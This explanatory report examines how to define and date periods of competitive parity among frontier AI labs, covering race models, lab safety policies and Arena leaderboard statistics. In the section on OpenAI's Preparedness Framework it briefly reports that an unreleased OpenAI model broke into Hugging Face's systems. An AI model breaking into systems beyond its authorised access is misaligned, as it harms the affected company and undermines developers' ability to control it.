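# Defining and measuring periods of competitive parity among frontier AI labs

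## What a parity period is and why people try to date one

A parity period is an unbroken stretch during which the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are nearly level with one another. Researchers and policy writers look for such periods because many of them expect close competition to make the companies less careful about what they release. But "nearly level" has no agreed meaning. A company can match its rivals on a mathematics test and trail them badly in sales, so the dates depend on what researchers measure and how small a gap they count as parity.

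### The labs and their models

Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks on a computer. A frontier lab is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT assistant, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes Muse Spark, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba (the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM).

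A lab releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, which it can do in several ways. Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.6 available on the same day through its chat site, the large cloud-computing services and its API, the interface that other firms' software uses to call the model. It also published a system card, which reports tests of the model's abilities and risks. Several Chinese labs publish open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a large table of models and their scores. The table also includes models that people can use only inside the developer's own product, and at least one, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, that the company had not released.

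Each score belongs to one model, but a lab has many models. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 together with a "mini" and a "nano" version. Epoch AI places the three between about 141 and 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. The natural convention is to let a lab's best model stand for the lab. The lead is then the distance between the best-placed lab and its nearest rival lab, which may differ from the gap between the top two models in a ranking because one lab may have made both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 2.7 points above GPT-5.5, also from OpenAI, and five points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had launched one week earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

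### Two predictions about close rivals

Parity matters because rivals who are nearly level are predicted to put less effort into safety. Testing a model takes time and staff. A lab that is far ahead can accept the delay, since nobody will overtake it in the meantime. A lab with a rival a few weeks behind may lose first place by waiting, so it is tempted to test less, and so is the rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the best-known formal version of this prediction, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the winner's level of safety depends on the capability gap between the first firm and the second.

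Writers on AI policy often call this a race to the bottom. The labs share the worry. OpenAI's Charter, cited in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern that late-stage development of artificial general intelligence could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". But most such statements are about competition in general and don't address how close the competitors are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes developers who build and deploy rapidly for strategic or economic advantage, which raises the risk of releasing unsafe systems. That description applies equally to a company far behind the leader and to two companies at parity.

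Rivals may instead imitate each other's precautions, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, partly in the hope that others would follow. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have done so since. The sequence suggests imitation, but there is no comparison case, and the same companies might have written such rules anyway under pressure from governments or their own staff. Imitation can also weaken safeguards. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

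A later exchange shows how much an observer has to decide before calling something imitation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Elon Musk answered "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that this reply outlined no policy. Altman's promise copies a specific precaution, whereas Musk's reply commits xAI to nothing. The debate was still going in December, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed a follow-up from Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

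Economic theory allows both outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that each choose, at every moment, how fast to develop. Safety knowledge advances at its own fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face the risk of a shared disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing its own) has both racing at full speed. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, so two pairs of evenly matched firms facing identical conditions might behave in opposite ways.

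The restrained equilibrium matters for recording parity because firms behave differently when they are tied than when one leads. A firm that is behind always races. A leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Tied firms both pause unless they are already too far beyond the threshold, so joint restraint is possible only when the firms are level. This result depends on disaster hurting both firms and on each being able to see what the other is doing. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until deployment, restraint became harder to sustain because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival responded.

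A little experimental evidence also suggests that the competitor who is behind takes more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired members of the public in a stylised race. In each round, a player chose a Safe move worth one step or an Unsafe move worth one and a half. The Unsafe move also paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. In the fullest versions of the analysis, with the other conditions at their baseline, the odds of an Unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

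These results should be treated with caution. The data did not support the preregistered hypotheses, which concerned the level of risk and players' attitudes to it, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. All pairs competed under the same rules, so the experiment did not compare tight races with loose ones. Still, if something like the effect of race position holds for companies, a useful record of parity has to show who was ahead as well as by how much.

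### Why an impression will not do

Testing either prediction requires comparing how the labs behaved when they were close with how they behaved when they were far apart. This is possible only if the gap between them has varied, and it seems to have. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. But comparing 2023 with 2026 is weak evidence by itself, because models could do less harm in 2023. Any change in the labs' behavior could come from closer competition or from more dangerous models. Dating several separate periods gives a better chance of telling these two effects apart.

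Impressions of parity also tend to rest on the behaviour that parity is supposed to explain. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches* (2026) took two launches on one day as a sign of how closely matched the companies had become. If hurried launches are the evidence for a tight race, they cannot also show that tight races produce hurried launches. Having a number is not enough to date parity between labs, either. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI evaporate, citing a fall from nine to two per cent in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems over thirteen months. Because that figure compares countries, it cannot be used to determine whether OpenAI was level with Anthropic in a given month.

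### One date: 5 February 2026

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, a model built mainly for programming, within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). The models' ECI scores are 0.3 points apart, well within the uncertainty of either score, so the companies were clearly at parity on that index. They were not at parity on revenue, because OpenAI earned much more.

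Other evidence from that week also conflicts. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reported first place for Anthropic's model on a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. OpenAI believed it had pulled ahead in programming, according to *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026), while Anthropic claimed the top score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a programming test.

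The labs' conduct that day did not settle which prediction is right either. Launching within minutes of a rival looks like haste, but both labs had also taken precautions. OpenAI released its model to paying ChatGPT users, but Goldman reported that the company delayed full API access and limited the riskier cybersecurity uses to vetted professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this was the first model the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its internal safety rules. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. Anthropic had built six new methods of detecting harmful responses in cybersecurity.

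Restricted access of this kind is a caution indicator, an observable sign of care before release. Other indicators are the time a lab spends on testing and a decision to delay. Outsiders rely on these signs because they cannot see most of the care a lab takes, but all of them are ambiguous. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.3 Codex because it feared what the model could do, so it might have released a weaker model without restrictions under the same competitive pressure. The number of restrictions can therefore rise because models become more dangerous, even if labs are no more careful than before. A long interval between training and launch may also reflect either thorough testing or a shortage of computers.

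### Four choices behind every measure

Anyone who wants to turn such days into a dated record has to decide which labs to compare, what to measure, which threshold to apply and which dates to use. Each decision can change the answer for February 2026.

Whether a period counts as one of parity depends on which labs are compared. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as dominating the frontier, whereas International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* treats the contest as one among four. Six days after the twin launches, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5, which scores about nine points lower on the ECI. February 2026 was therefore a month of parity between the two leaders, but not one in which a Chinese lab had also drawn level.

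Several kinds of data can be used to measure parity. Preference leaderboards rank models by Arena score, a rating computed from users' votes between two anonymous answers. Benchmark indices such as the ECI combine many tests and also show how many months a lab is behind the frontier. Release dates give the time to match, the number of days between a record-setting release and the first rival release that equals it. Market shares show how widely use is spread among developers. Revenue shows which developers are paid for that use, and companies often state it as a run rate (recent income scaled up to a full year).

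These measures are not interchangeable, and the choice between them should depend on the theory being tested. Armstrong and his co-authors' argument concerns a gap in capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which finds that fragmentation of the industry shifts its resources toward speed. A measure of how many developers share the field comes closer to capturing that fragmentation. For Fudenberg and Koh, the capabilities a lab has not yet deployed also matter, and no public ranking captures those.

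Parity then means a lead smaller than some threshold, and the choice of threshold can determine whether two labs count as level. With a threshold of one ECI point, the two models of 5 February are level, but GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in April are not. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges overlap for both pairs, so an analyst who calls two labs level whenever their ranges overlap would find parity on both occasions.

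To date a parity period, an analyst must choose which date to use for each model. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 model a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, so the start of a lead based on o3 can shift by nearly four months depending on the choice. The analyst must also say how long parity has to last before it counts as a period.

What the labs knew at the time also matters when dating a parity period, because a lab plans its testing before launch day. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6, it claimed an advantage of about 144 rating points on a test of office work over GPT-5.2, which it called the industry's next-best model. OpenAI released a newer model within minutes. If Anthropic's staff believed in that advantage when deciding how much to test, they made the decision as a lab in the lead would, even though the index marks the date as level.

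## What counts as close

Anthropic's belief in February 2026 that it was ahead could have affected how carefully it tested only if the lead was big enough to matter. Whether a lead is big enough can be judged by comparing it with the progress a lab would gain by dropping its precautions, or with a fixed ratio, or by counting it in months. The labs' own policies also contain looser definitions. Each definition requires different data, some of which outsiders cannot get.

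### A lead big enough to pay for precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins, so any increase in safety reduces a team's progress by the same amount. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

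A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable both are, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Armstrong and colleagues give the result in a few lines, but the steps are easy to fill in. If the leader wins with safety s, the laggard can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the laggard has to make up the lead by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. If it goes only just below, it can expect almost s − Δ. Undercutting therefore pays when

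s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

As long as the leader's safety is above Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, the laggard gains by undercutting. The leader then cuts its own safety to get back in front, because it prefers winning with slightly fewer precautions to losing. The cuts continue until the leader reaches Δ/e, where the laggard no longer gains by responding and the leader has no reason to go lower. The leader's safety is therefore Δ/e, capped at 1.

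If enmity is 0.5, the lead is 0.1 and both teams start with total safety, the leader wins and the laggard can expect a payoff of 0.5. By cutting its safety to just under 0.9, the laggard would win and could expect nearly 0.9, so it cuts and the leader responds. The cutting stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.2, because the laggard would have to drop below 0.1 to win and can already expect 0.1 by losing. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent. If the lead is 0.5 instead, the cutting never starts, because the laggard would have to go below 0.5 to beat a leader with total safety and can already expect 0.5 by losing. Both results agree with the formula in the paper, which gives safety levels of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.5/0.5 = 1.

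In this model, whether a lead counts as "close" depends on the enmity between teams. The smallest lead that allows total safety equals the enmity, so a lead of 0.1 is ample between teams that hardly mind losing to each other and nearly useless between bitter rivals. Below that threshold, safety rises steadily with the lead. At an enmity of 0.5, leads of 0.05 and 0.4 both count as close, but the leader's safety is 0.1 with the smaller lead and 0.8 with the larger. Sorting dates into parity and non-parity hides that difference.

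Small leads are more common when more teams compete. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, so the average lead is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth of μ with five. A crowded field is more dangerous in this version of the model because the second-place team is usually close behind. A lead of a given size allows the same amount of safety however many teams there are, because the leader only has to worry about the team in second place.

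Applying the formula to real labs requires converting their leads into the model's units, which no leaderboard does. One unit is the progress a team would gain by going from total safety to none. Suppose all of a lab's precautions delay a release by two months. A one-month lead is then 0.5 units, which is enough for total safety at an enmity of 0.5. If the precautions take ten months, the same lead is only 0.1 units, which is enough for a fifth of the precautions at the same enmity. So if more dangerous models need longer testing, two labs can become closer in the model's units while the gap between their scores stays the same.

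The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas the labs release models every few months and the runner-up keeps most of its customers. Losing a round may therefore hurt less than the model implies, which would correspond to low enmity and make even small leads sufficient. But a lab that expects the race to end with one company in control would have good reason to treat each round as decisive.

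### Measured closeness and believed closeness

In the derivation above, both teams know the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own. They consider this last case fairly realistic, since researchers may know their resources without knowing how hard AI is to build.

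When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same level of safety. A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win but accepts more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. These two effects balance when safety equals μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, again with a maximum of 1. When each team knows only its own capability, x, its safety is x/(en − e + 1). For two teams at an enmity of 0.5, that is x/1.5. More capable teams take more care because they probably have a comfortable lead.

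The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.5:

| What the teams know | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 78% | 56% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 23% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues go further in their abstract, writing that danger increases the more teams know about each other, but their results don't fully support this. When enmity is low and capability counts for little compared with risk-taking (a low μ), the race is safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

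The reason is that teams take more risks when they can see they are nearly level, while a team that can see it is well ahead takes fewer. With capabilities of 0.6 and 0.59, and enmity still at 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4 if each team knows only its own capability, but 0.02 if both can see that the lead is 0.01. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.3, the leader's safety instead rises from 0.8 to 1 once it can see how far ahead it is. If real labs behave similarly, a public ranking could increase the pressure during a parity period and reduce it at other times.

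A lab's beliefs about the lead may therefore matter more than the lead itself. A leader that is 0.5 ahead but thinks it is 0.1 ahead will choose a safety level of 0.2, as if the race were close. If a leader is 0.1 ahead but thinks it is 0.5 ahead, it will choose total safety, and a better-informed laggard can win with safety just under 0.9. The chance of disaster is then about 10 per cent, instead of the 80 per cent it would be if the leader knew its true lead.

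Scores published later can show how close two labs were, but not how close the labs thought they were. The best public evidence of what they thought is what they wrote at the time, such as Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2. But launch announcements are also advertising, and a lab is unlikely to announce that a rival is about to overtake it, so they probably make more labs look confident of their lead than actually were.

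### Two precedents with published cut-offs

Economists and scholars of war have both had to distinguish close rivals from distant ones. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors did so for British industries in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). In their theory, firms that are level, or "neck-and-neck", innovate more when competition gets tougher, because pulling ahead lets them escape a rival that is cutting into their profits. A firm that has fallen behind may innovate less, because tougher competition reduces what it would earn by catching up. To test this, they measured how far each firm's productivity fell short of the best in its industry, averaged the gaps within each industry, and treated industries with a below-median gap as more neck-and-neck.

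An analyst could compute the lead for every month since 2023 and count the months below the median as parity. This method is easy to apply, but it would label half the months as close even if the labs had been far apart throughout. Adding new months could also change the labels on old ones.

Aghion and his co-authors had found that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. When Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American data in 2013, he found a mild decline throughout. He proposed that American industries were less neck-and-neck than British ones. Using each country's own median as the threshold can't test that, because half the industries in each country would count as close by definition. For the same reason, comparing the labs of 2023 with those of 2026 requires a threshold that means the same thing in both years.

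In *The War Ledger* (1980), the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler considered a rising state at parity once it had at least 80 per cent of the dominant state's power, which they measured mainly by gross national product. They expected a major war to be most likely when the rising state was overtaking the dominant one.

Ratios only make sense on a scale with a true zero. A country with no output has a gross national product of zero, but a score of zero on the ECI does not mean an absence of capability. The weakest of the three GPT-5 versions from August 2025 scores about 94 per cent as high as the strongest, so the 80 per cent rule would put OpenAI's smallest model at parity with its flagship. The rule suits revenue or user numbers better. Even there, an analyst would have to justify choosing 80 per cent, since nothing about competition between companies implies that particular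 threshold.

Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino criticized this line of research in *Lost in Transition* (2009), arguing that power transitions have been rare and mostly peaceful, and have more often resulted from major wars than caused them. Haste could similarly produce parity among labs, since a lab that skips tests to release sooner may catch up by doing so. A researcher who compares the dates will find skipped tests and parity together, and needs to know which came first to tell whether parity led to the haste or resulted from it.

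### Lead as time

If a lead matters because it gives a lab time for safety work, it is simplest to measure it in months. Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts strategies for dealing with misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) by how much political will they require and how much time they allow. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on the problem, then quickly hands over to AI systems, even if the arrangement is makeshift. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works with little institutional support and limited computing power.

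These ranges help show what a lead is good for, though they were not meant as a test of parity. According to Epoch AI's record, no model since GPT-4 has topped the ECI for much more than three months. On Greenblatt's scale, a three-month lead is near the bottom of what Plan C assumes, and the company would have to use nearly all of that time for safety work. Someone following the rankings might still call three months in first place a clear lead.

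The number of months a given score gap represents also changes with the rate of progress. A five-point gap represents six months of progress when the best scores rise by ten points a year, and three months when they rise by twenty. If progress speeds up, a constant gap in points becomes a shrinking lead in months, a change that can be detected with a threshold set in months but not with one set in points.

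Usable time is hard to measure because it depends on when a rival will catch up. An analyst can look back and count how many months behind the rival was, but the leader has to plan its testing, and decide how much of its lead to use, before it knows. A lab with a six-month lead that pauses for five months has one month left, so a lab that wants to stay safely in front will treat only part of its lead as available. Two labs with the same lead would have different amounts of usable time if one was more willing to be overtaken.

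### Company promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules that depend on how close their competitors are, but neither specifies numerically how large a lead must be. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. GovAI notes that these commitments included a pause in development, although Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise them if others did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced much of this with recommendations for the whole industry and a short appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

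If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In February 2026, a highly capable model was one that Anthropic judged able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

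Anthropic does not define "significant" in points, months or any other unit. The promise takes effect only on clear evidence, but the duty to delay ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. Uncertainty about rivals therefore counts against delay in both cases. The promise does not apply to a model that is not highly capable, however large the lead.

A separate promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and will delay until it can. Neither promise requires a delay when a close rival has weak or unknown safeguards, which is the case that worries people most about parity. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also pause in situations the appendix does not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version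 3.4* (July 2026) keeps that addition and the original wording on a significant lead.

By July, however, Anthropic had changed the capability threshold that is meant to match its definition of "highly capable". A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Changes like these can alter when the promise about a lead applies, even if Anthropic's lead stays the same.

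OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains nearly the opposite response to a close rival. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to individual agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". "Close" here means close to building artificial general intelligence, so two labs could be exactly level for years without triggering the promise if both were far from that goal. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the other project shared its values.

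A later OpenAI rule concerns rivals' behaviour and hardly depends on a lead. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. A lab well behind OpenAI could trigger this rule if its model was dangerous enough and poorly protected, so an analyst who tracked only top-ranked rivals might miss the relevant release.

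Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The worry is understandable, because a company that may loosen its rules after a rival's careless release has promised less than one that keeps its rules regardless. The four conditions limit how far OpenAI could go, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met three of them. The clause may also be temporary, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

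### What an outsider could check

| Definition of close | Data required | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Lead below enmity, from Armstrong and colleagues | Capabilities, progress gained by skipping precautions, enmity | A rough version of the capability gap |
| Gap below the median, from Aghion and co-authors | Comparable scores for many dates | All of it, if the scores are public |
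| At least 80 per cent of the leader, from Organski and Kugler | A measure with a true zero, such as revenue | All of it, if companies publish figures |
| Months of usable lead, from Greenblatt | When rivals will catch up, and how much of the lead the leader will spend | Past intervals between models |
| No "significant lead", from Anthropic | Anthropic's beliefs about rivals' coming models | Announced delays and some of the reasoning |
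| A rival "comes close", from OpenAI's Charter | The chance that a rival will soon build AGI | Whether OpenAI begins to assist it |
| A rival's high-risk release, from OpenAI | The rival's capabilities and safeguards | The release, and any acknowledgement by OpenAI |

The two academic cut-offs, a median and an 80 per cent ratio, are the easiest to verify because anyone with the data can reproduce them. They also have the weakest connection to caution, since neither marks the point at which a lab would start cutting its tests. The race model connects directly to caution, but it depends on enmity, which nobody can observe.

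Among the company rules, OpenAI's 2025 clause has the clearest public test because OpenAI promises to acknowledge any change. If it announces an adjustment, outsiders can identify the rival's release and argue about whether that release had weaker safeguards. Silence is harder to interpret because OpenAI may have kept its requirements as they were, or it may have relaxed them and broken its promise to say so.

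Anthropic's promise depends on a belief, but the company has agreed to leave some record of it. Its regular Risk Report must describe what it knows about how its current and future models compare with competitors' if it concludes that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly because its own contribution is small. The public version may omit passages. If the omissions are significant and the report covers highly capable models, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete copy and publish comments. The reviewer could therefore judge whether a claimed lead, or a claimed lack of one, was reasonable. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of its scenarios applies.

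According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders publicly proposed at the end of 2026 that companies should prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason in steps. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because the company calculated them with internal code. Perplexity could help a lab track its own progress, but nobody can yet use it to determine which of two labs is ahead.

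OpenAI said it had put itself at some competitive disadvantage by pausing training of its most capable models, without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. In the race model, each team can work out how much safety its rival will choose, but real labs have to guess both that and the size of the lead.

### Statistical, practical and strategic ties

Two labs can be tied in three senses, and each requires different evidence. In a statistical tie, the measurements are too imprecise to show which lab is ahead, as with the two models of 5 February 2026 on the ECI. More votes or more test questions can end such a tie even though neither model has changed. An analyst who defines parity by overlapping error margins will therefore find less of it as the data improve.

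A practical tie exists when the difference between two models is too small to affect what people do with them. Suppose two models solve 90.0 and 90.4 per cent of the problems in a very large test. The test may leave no doubt about which is better, but most buyers would still choose by price or speed. How small the difference must be depends on the use. A company that runs a model on millions of documents may care about 0.4 points, because each error costs it money, while someone drafting letters would never notice.

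A strategic tie exists when the leader does not think it can take more time over precautions without losing its place. This is the kind of tie that the race model describes and that the two predictions about caution depend on. It can occur without the other kinds, since a lab may have the best model by a wide margin and still expect a rival to overtake it next week. Conversely, a lab may be level with a rival on every public test but feel secure because it has a much better model nearly ready.

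The distinction also helps with claims about countries. Abiri argues that leads disappear so quickly that a government that drops safety rules to gain speed gives up lasting protection for a temporary advantage. This is a claim about strategy. It depends only on a lead being too short-lived to justify the lost protection, not on the United States and China being tied today, either statistically or practically. His figure of a two per cent gap cannot establish the claim by itself, because a two per cent gap that lasts for years is worth more than a nine per cent gap that disappears within months.

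An analyst can establish a statistical tie from scores, and can judge whether there was a practical tie from scores and users' choices together. To identify a strategic tie, the analyst also needs to know what the leader expected its rivals to release and how long the leader's remaining tests would take. Some of this may emerge later in risk reports, court records or interviews with former staff. Until then, public data can show only when a strategic tie was plausible, and the labs may have felt the pressure earlier or later than those dates suggest.

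## Preference leaderboards

Preference leaderboards rank models from nearly every lab on one scale, so they are an obvious place to look for ties. The best known is Arena, a website where visitors type their own requests and vote between two unnamed models' answers. On 22 November 2026, its main text leaderboard listed 427 models and drew on 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). The votes measure which answers people prefer in everyday chat, but they are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, the kind of ability that leads labs to restrict a release.

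### From votes to scores

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for turning the results of head-to-head contests into ratings. Each AI model gets one score, and the difference between two scores determines how often voters should prefer one model's answers to the other's. On Arena's scale:

Expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A program searches for the scores that make the actual votes most likely. Many people call these Elo scores because the Elo chess rating system uses the same curve. Chess federations update their ratings game by game, whereas Arena fits all the votes together, so the order of the votes doesn't matter.

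| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 39 | 55.6% |
| 100 | 64.0% |

When two models are nearly level, each extra rating point raises the stronger model's expected win rate by about a seventh of a percentage point. With a 100-point gap, which looks large in a ranking, the weaker model still wins more than a third of the time. Someone who used both models every day might not notice a 4-point gap, even if it were real.

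The method lets Arena compare models that have seldom been paired directly. If voters prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is about 70 points. If they also prefer B to C 60 per cent of the time, A should beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent of the time. Real votes may not fit this pattern. A might be strong at programming and C at fiction, so that voters prefer A to C only half the time, and then no set of scores can match all three results. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) notes that a single score may not reproduce models' overall win rates when their strengths differ by category. A model's overall score therefore depends partly on what Arena's visitors ask about.

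### Margins of error and adjustments

A model's score is less certain when it is based on few votes. In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,526 points, with a margin of error of 10 points, from 4,273 votes, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,375 votes and a margin of 3 points. Halving the margin takes about four times as many votes, because it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes. Two models with 84,000 votes each and a gap of 4 points would still be statistically tied, because the difference between two scores is more uncertain than either score alone.

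Overlapping margins don't prove a tie, so treating every overlap as parity will miss some real leads. In the same week, Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, had 1,511 points, give or take 6, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,526, give or take 10. Their ranges overlapped slightly, but the models would be level only if both scores were well off in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, the margin on the 15-point difference is the square root of 10² + 6², or about 12 points. The difference is larger than its margin, so Google's model was probably ahead.

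Arena also publishes a range of possible ranks for each model. Mehr News, an Iranian news agency, explains that the range shows the uncertainty in the rankings, since a lead of a few points does not establish that one model is better. Given the mid-November margins of error, Gemini 4 Carbon could plausibly have ranked from first to third.

Voters tend to favour long answers with headings and bullet points, so a lab could raise its model's score by making the answers longer. Arena's style control adds length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry fit, which attributes part of a win to presentation instead of the model. Scores with and without style control measure different things, so a series that switches between them could show a change in the lead caused only by the switch.

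Arena's own method changes can do the same. It had been turning a tenth of its ordinary chats with a single model into contests between two models, and on 12 May 2026 it began counting those votes. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the conversation. Arena corrected for both biases when fitting the scores. But the new votes also came from longer and harder requests, with more programming, and Arena warned that scores would shift slightly as it added votes from March onwards. A small change in the lead between April and June might therefore have come from the method rather than from any model.

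### What a lead of 2.7 per cent means

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares the United States and China using Arena scores with style control on. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The institute describes this as a lead of 2.7 per cent and concludes that the gap between the countries has effectively closed.

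The 39-point lead is meaningful in points but not as a percentage, because Arena's scale, like the ECI, has no true zero. Arena could raise or lower every score by the same amount without changing any expected win rate. If it subtracted 1,000, the scores would be 503 and 464 and the lead would be 8.4 per cent. If it added 10,000, the lead would be 0.3 per cent. In both cases, voters would still be expected to prefer the American model about 55.6 per cent of the time.

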